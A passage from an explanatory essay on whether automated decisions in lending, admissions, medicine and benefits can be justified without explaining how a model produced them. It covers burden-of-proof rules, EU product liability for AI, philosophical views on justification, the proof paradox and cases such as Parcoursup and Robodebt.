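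Such a test shows that the program responds to a graduation year, but an adjudicator still has to decide whether it is allowed to. Sometimes this will be the only point in dispute. Stewart acknowledges that an employer could argue that "25 years' experience" is more informative than "extensive experience". The 15-point threshold is only illustrative, since it rests partly on informal tests of how much scores vary by chance. Many people would need help choosing useful changes to test, so Stewart proposes standard sets of tests and publicly funded services to run them.

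### Who has to prove what

If nobody can reconstruct how a decision was made, the outcome of the case often depends on who bears the burden of proof. This is normally the claimant, who usually has less information than the defendant. Discrimination law and the EU's new product liability rules both shift part of the burden to the defendant.

EU discrimination law requires claimants to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The defendant must then prove that there was none. The Court of Justice applied this idea to an opaque pay system in *Danfoss* (1989). A Danish employer paid individual supplements under criteria that its staff could not understand, and men earned 6.85% more on average than women. The Court held that when a pay system completely lacks transparency and women in a relatively large group earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does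 not discriminate. An employer that sets pay with a model nobody can interpret would be in much the same position.

Statistics like these are hard for a single rejected applicant to get. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a job applicant who suspects discrimination has no right under EU discrimination law to learn whether the employer hired someone else or what criteria it used. But a court may consider the employer's refusal to disclose any information when deciding whether to presume discrimination.

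Under the main US federal statute on race and sex discrimination in employment, if a claimant shows that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, the employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Claimants usually have to identify the particular practice that caused the harm, which would be difficult with a complex hiring model. But if the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the statute lets the court treat the whole process as one practice. An employer therefore gains little by arguing that its model cannot be broken down into parts. In claims of intentional discrimination, the burden of persuading the court stays with the claimant.

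The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 goes further for people whom a defective product has injured. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software and AI systems. Suppose a hospital's neural network misses a tumour on a scan, and the patient sues the manufacturer. The patient still has to prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them, but the directive helps in several ways:

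1. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, and the court may require the manufacturer to present the material in an understandable form.
2. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the patient shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.
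3. If the manufacturer discloses the evidence but the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes whichever of them was too hard to prove.

The directive's preamble adds that claimants do not have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that proof is too difficult. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with evidence that no competent reader could have seen the tumour on that scan. A complete record of the case would help with this, so manufacturers have a financial reason to keep one. The directive does not define how probable "likely" is, so national courts may apply different thresholds.

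These rules cover death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Financial loss or discrimination alone is not enough for a claim, so the rules would not help the refused borrower or the Houston teachers. The European Commission proposed a separate directive with similar presumptions for claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025. A borrower in the EU contesting a refusal therefore has to rely mainly on data protection, consumer credit and discrimination law.

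## Can an output be justified without explaining how it was produced?

An output can often be justified without explaining how it was produced. An organisation can justify relying on a model by showing what the model is for, how it was designed and how well it did in tests, even if nobody can trace how it reached a particular output. But test results support a general policy better than they support a decision about one person. To justify that decision, the organisation also needs correct facts about the person and a rule that covers them. If the rule leaves the organisation a choice, a good reason for the result may not show why the organisation chose it.

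### Purpose, design and test results

The American legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in 2019 that government agencies can use machine learning and still meet their legal duties of openness. They separate "fishbowl transparency", which lets the public watch what officials do, from "reasoned transparency", which requires officials to give reasons for their actions. In their view, an agency can give adequate reasons by stating an algorithm's purpose, describing how developers built it to serve that purpose, and reporting how accurate it was in tests. They do not think the agency has to explain why the algorithm gave a particular person their score.

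A lender could offer the same kind of justification. It could say that it wants to avoid loans that borrowers won't repay, that its program searched past loans for the weights with the smallest average error, and that tests show its scores are well calibrated, so that about 77 in 100 people who score 0.77 default. Courts look for similar test results when deciding whether to admit a program's output as evidence.

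An approach called design publicity goes further and requires the organisation to publish the system's goal, any limits on how it may pursue that goal, how the organisation turned these into numbers, its test results, and proof that it applied the same system to everybody. A general statement of purpose hides the choices involved in turning goals into numbers. For example, a lender can count borrowers as in default after one late month or only when it writes off the debt. If it trains a model simply to make as few errors as possible, it treats rejecting a good customer as being as bad as approving a loan that defaults. The lender can prove consistent use with a published cryptographic commitment while keeping the model's weights secret.

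The case for applying this to individual decisions draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that if institutions are just and people apply their rules consistently, the results for individuals are just too. On this view, a borrower who would have repaid has no complaint when a well-designed model, applied to everyone alike, wrongly predicts otherwise. This is convincing for errors that nobody could reasonably have avoided. But it does not justify the result for a borrower whose file contains someone else's missed payments, because that mistake has nothing to do with the model's design.

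### Trust without understanding

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) argues that people can trust a reliable model without understanding how it works, if its use has a sound ethical justification. The paper compares such a model to paracetamol. Researchers still do not fully know how the drug relieves pain, but people rely on it because of clinical testing and the institutions that oversee it.

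The argument depends on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Babic and colleagues imagine John, who gives blood because the blood service will test it for an infection he fears he has. His reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting other patients at risk. In their view, methods such as LIME and SHAP are supposed to provide motivating reasons but don't. An organisation that offers only normative reasons makes no claim about what happened inside the model.

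They apply this to an algorithm that ranks 100 patients waiting for a kidney. It puts 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, ahead of 50 Black patients in their twenties, all in good health. It is hard to see what could justify this queue, and nobody has to open the model to notice the problem. They add that if a random draw had produced the same order, someone might defend it as a fair procedure, although they doubt that chance is an acceptable way to allocate organs in normal times. But then a reviewer would have to find out whether there really was a draw, which is a question about how the output arose. (A fair draw would put all 50 white patients first about once in 10^29 attempts.)

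Another of their examples shows why explanation matters. They describe a fully transparent algorithm for allocating organs that is fair except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Patients who understood this algorithm would trust it less, so understanding is not enough for trust. But they would distrust it only because they could read the rule. If a neural network contained the same penalty, its overall results could look good and patients would go on trusting it.

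A justification can consist entirely of normative reasons, but a reviewer may need an explanation to find out whether those reasons apply. For example, a hospital might treat the sickest flu patients first and find that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The three philosophers say the policy may still be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but perhaps not if the hospital's measure misses illness in Black patients. Someone has to examine how the measure works to tell which is the case.

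### Reasons owed to the public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) argues that an institution with power over people must do more than make good decisions. It must also follow proper procedures and have the right to decide, and citizens must be able to tell that it meets both conditions. A "mere justification" shows only that the decision was a good one. Lazar imagines a town that secretly appoints 1,000 residents as litter constables and keeps no record of their names. Even if the constables give only sensible orders, none of them can show that they are entitled to give them.

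Defenders of accuracy reply that a patient would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain better. Lazar accepts this for medicine, where trials can measure success, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same outcome. These conditions often fail elsewhere. A lender's interests differ from an applicant's, and the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can check that a score of 0.77 means a 77% risk of default only if it or another lender has lent to similar applicants.

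In *Explanation < Justification*, Gillis and Simons (2019) define accountability as a relationship in which an institution has to justify its conduct to someone who can impose a sanction if the justification is inadequate. They think this should usually be a regulator, because individuals have little information and even less power. The institution still has to explain some things, but at the right level. In their example, a driver wakes up in hospital and receives a report on the forces and molecules involved in the crash, but wanted to know why a wheel came off a month after Ford had serviced the car.

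They make the same complaint about an imagined Facebook tool that lets users change their recorded gender or location and see how their news feed changes. Users would learn what affects the feed, but not why Facebook built it to maximize engagement.

In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Pamuk raises a different problem with telling people only what to change. Child protection agencies in the United States use algorithms to estimate the risk that a child will be harmed at home. If such a system told parents they could keep their child by moving house or starting mental health treatment, they would have little choice but to comply, and no way to ask whether the advice made sense. The explanation would help them keep their child but also give the state more control over their lives. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system to the public instead, by standards that citizens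 set politically.

These critics' views are closer to design publicity than they first appear. Lazar mostly asks for explanations of the decision system, including its rules, its data and who authorised it, and would let elected representatives receive these in confidence if publishing them would do harm. An organisation could provide most of this without tracing how any individual output was produced. The remaining disagreement is about what the organisation owes a person who says the system got their case wrong.

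### Contesting a decision against a stated standard

Some European scholars want justification to go further than a general defence of the system. The data protection scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri argued in 2021 that the GDPR requires companies to justify automated decisions as well as explain them. A company would have to show that a decision complied with the regulation's principles, which include lawfulness, fairness, accuracy and using no more data than necessary. A lender could explain exactly how an applicant's years at their address affected a score and still fail this test because it did not need the information. Under Górski's proposal for credit scoring, a legal justification would similarly have to show that the Consumer Credit Directive permits the lender to use each item of data.

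Clément Hénin and Daniel Le Métayer developed a procedure for disputes over algorithmic decisions, based on their idea of justification by an external norm, and tried it on a credit decision system. The person affected can challenge either the norm or the organisation's evidence that the norm supports the decision.

Tajouri and colleagues imagine a bank that cites its 45% debt limit to an applicant, who objects that a new permanent job has raised their income. The bank replies only that the limit applies to everyone. It thus defends a standard the applicant had not disputed and ignores the new fact. Suppose the applicant's monthly repayments are 900 euros. That is 47% of the old income of 1,900 euros but 41% of a new income of 2,200, which is within the limit. The bank and the applicant can settle this without knowing anything about the bank's model.

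The procedure works well when there is a written standard. But organisations often use machine learning because nobody has managed to write one, and a reviewer may then have little to test the decision against except the model's general accuracy.

### What rejected students were told

The complaints about Parcoursup show that a justification can satisfy the law without persuading the person affected. Tajouri and colleagues study this problem using the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who analysed how people reach agreement through argument, and the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, who judged arguments by whether their audience accepts them. The researchers distinguish four models of giving reasons and apply them to French university admissions.

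| Model | What an explanation reports | What a justification appeals to | What happened in French admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | How the calculation worked | Scientific and technical standards | Support staff described the algorithm, but applicants wanted advice on which courses to choose |
| Norm-oriented | The norms that shaped the design | Compliance with a norm, even one the designers never considered | Officials cited the law, and applicants cited merit |
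| Expressive | The designers' motives and values | Values the recipient shares | Officials praised efficient matching, and families felt the process was dehumanized |
| Communicative | Whatever the recipient needs in order to understand, worked out in discussion | Arguments the recipient can accept after a real exchange | Applicants seldom got a discussion |

Tajouri and colleagues favour the communicative model for decisions this sensitive. Parcoursup matches applicants with courses nationally, but each university sets its own criteria, and some use local algorithms to rank candidates. A good defence of the national matching method therefore doesn't justify a particular department's decision to rank a candidate low.

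Conversations with applicants would take a lot of staff time. Some programme managers receive between 500 and 1,000 requests for reasons within a short period and send standard replies. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 conversations would take one person more than eight working weeks. Conversations also would not create more places, so some good candidates would still be disappointed, however well the university argued its case. The evidence of discontent comes largely from people who contested their rejections. In a 2019 survey, 27% of students called the platform unfair.

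Admissions to master's courses show a more serious failure. According to research that Tajouri and colleagues cite, the rules prohibit selecting candidates on grades, but the director of one law programme said that grades decided admission in practice. The platform then told rejected candidates that their level was "satisfactory", while successful ones had been "excellent". This sounds like an ordinary academic judgment, but the justification held up only as long as nobody knew how the decision was made, because an honest explanation would have shown that the programme had used a prohibited criterion.

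### Which 23 of the 100?

Suppose the lender's scores are perfectly calibrated, and 100 applicants receive the refused borrower's score of 0.77. Of these, 77 would default and 23 would repay. If each repaid loan earns the lender 1,000 euros and each default costs it 1,000, lending to all 100 would earn 23,000 euros and lose 77,000. Refusing them all is a sound policy, but it turns away 23 people who would have repaid, and the lender cannot tell from the score who they are.

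A model can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling applicants apart. If 30% of all applicants default, a model that gives every applicant a score of 0.30 fits this description. A better model could divide the 100 applicants further. Suppose 20 of them missed payments while they were in hospital, and 12 of those 20 would repay, compared with only 11 of the other 80.

| Group | Would repay | Would default | Share defaulting |
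|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments while in hospital | 12 | 8 | 40% |
| Everyone else | 11 | 69 | 86% |
| All 100 | 23 | 77 | 77% |

The score of 0.77 is correct for the whole group, but an applicant who can prove a hospital stay belongs to a group the lender's threshold would accept. In another of Tajouri and colleagues' dialogues, a borrower responds this way, and the lender agrees that its general rule may not hold and offers a review. Accuracy justifies treating the borrower as one of the 100 until someone produces a relevant fact the model did not have.

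Lazar adds that developers can often choose between several models that perform about equally well overall but score particular people differently. If one model gives the borrower 0.77 and another gives 0.45, the lender cannot justify refusing the loan by pointing to accuracy, because the two models are about equally accurate. The lender needs another reason for its choice of model, or should at least treat the case as uncertain.

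### The gatecrasher

Lawyers and philosophers have debated the same difficulty for decades as the proof paradox. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the best-known example in 1977. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid and 501 climbed over the fence. There are no tickets and no witnesses. The organiser sues one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of admission. The probability that this person did not pay is 0.501, and a civil claimant normally has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. Yet almost everyone thinks the organiser should lose. If he could win this case, he could win the same case against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

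Cohen concluded that proof in court does not depend on mathematical probability. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that a court needs evidence with a suitable causal connection to what the defendant did. The testimony of a witness who saw the defendant on the fence has that connection, but the count of paying spectators would be the same whichever spectator the organiser sued. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher asked whether the evidence would have been different if the defendant had paid. The attendance figures would not have been, so people who expected courts to rely on them would have less reason to pay. Martin Smith's test is whether a mistake would need explaining. A witness's mistake would need an explanation, such as bad light or a lie, whereas 499 errors in 1,000 are to be expected from the attendance figures.

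David Kaye gives a more practical reply, that the organiser should have brought better evidence and that its absence counts against him. Others accept that strong enough statistics can prove a case, and point out that courts convict people on DNA matches. Thomson's supporters can answer that the DNA came from the suspect's own body.

A credit refusal does not raise the paradox in its full form. The lender is not accusing the borrower of anything but predicting what the borrower will do, which no one can have witnessed yet. If the file is right, the missed payments are also the borrower's own conduct, so the borrower could have changed the score by paying on time. Kaye's point still applies to a lender that could have checked the payment records cheaply and didn't.

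The paradox matters much more when software reports something a person has already done. Australia's Robodebt system looked for overpaid benefits by averaging each person's annual income over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, and nothing after that, would have earned 26,000 dollars. The system would average this to 1,000 dollars a fortnight, even for fortnights in which the person truthfully reported no income and claimed benefits. Every fortnightly figure would be wrong, although the annual total was right. Lazar uses Robodebt to show why explanations matter, since an account of how the system worked revealed that it was applying a rule it should not have applied.

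### Arguments built beside the model

An organisation can also leave its model unexplained and use a separate system to generate arguments for the result. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) discusses a proposal to run a system that reasons from precedents alongside a machine-learning program that predicts the outcomes of legal cases. CATO, one of a long line of precedent-based systems, covers American trade secrets law and describes each case using 26 factors, 13 favouring each side. It finds similar past cases, looks for differences and generates replies to likely objections.

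Bench-Capon groups the factors by legal issue so that the system reports only the points on which the sides disagreed. In the worked example, *Boeing v. Sierracin* (1987), Sierracin, a supplier, used Boeing's confidential drawings to make and sell cockpit windows. Sierracin could argue that Boeing had shown the drawings to outsiders and disclosed them in negotiations. In response, the system reports that Boeing had restricted what outsiders could do with the drawings and that Sierracin knew they were confidential. It cites a precedent for preferring each answer.

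One of those precedents dates from 1993, six years after the court decided the case. It may well support the result, but the court cannot have relied on it. An argument that a parallel system attached to a machine-learning prediction might likewise support the prediction, but it could not be how the model produced it, even if every precedent cited predated the case.

A parallel system that is given the predictor's answer in advance will also tend to produce arguments for whichever side the predictor picked. Bench-Capon notes that when a CATO-style system explains a decided case, the outcome settles which arguments succeeded. The parallel system would be a better check if it reached its own conclusion first, so that a person could review the case when the two results differed. Even then, legal experts would have to define the factors, and many facts are matters of degree, such as how carefully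 a company guarded its secrets. And if the parallel system's results always matched the predictor's, the organisation could discard the predictor.

A language model can draft reasons in fields where nobody has written down the factors. The administrative Turing test of Olsen, Slosser and colleagues is one way to check the quality of these reasons. A caseworker and the software each draft a decision in the same case, and an experienced official compares the drafts without knowing who or what wrote each one. If the official regularly finds the software's reasons as good as the caseworker's, that is evidence that the software's reasons meet the ordinary standard for a justification.

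The test reveals little about why the software reached its result, and an official who reads one case at a time can miss a pattern. Suppose a bank refuses a foreign applicant who earns 2,200 euros, citing a minimum income of 2,500, and approves a local applicant with the same income, citing a minimum of 2,000. Either limit would be reasonable. Only someone who reads both letters will notice that the bank has no fixed limit. Reviewers therefore need to compare the drafted reasons across many similar cases. Babic and colleagues are sceptical of automated justification for another reason. They argue that facts about past cases or public opinion cannot determine which ethical principle should prevail.

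### When an unused reason is good enough

A reviewer can accept a justification that played no part in the decision if the law allowed only one result. In the benefits claim with the eight-month-old medical report, the refusal stands, whatever the model relied on, if the agency had to refuse any claim without a recent report. The agency must also have refused other claimants with old reports. If it overlooks the rule for citizens and enforces it against foreigners, the rule neither explains nor justifies the difference in treatment.

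The position changes if the agency may accept an older report in cases of hardship. Good reasons might then support either result, so a sound argument for refusal does not show that the claimant's nationality played no part in the choice. A separate justification proves less as the decision-maker's discretion increases. The reviewer has to look at how the decision was made, for instance by rerunning the model with a different nationality or by comparing the claimant with similar people who succeeded.

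Some legal rules exclude reasons that the decision-maker did not rely on, even if they are good ones. American courts apply such a rule when they review federal agencies' decisions. A contract can have the same effect if it promises a particular procedure, as UnitedHealth's insurance documents did.

New facts can also justify a result that was wrong when the organisation reached it. Suppose the refused borrower proves that both missed payments were somebody else's, which lowers the score to 0.40. The lender then discovers a large debt the borrower had not mentioned. The lender may now have good grounds to refuse the loan, but it still has to correct the payment record, and it cannot use the debt to show that its original decision was sound.
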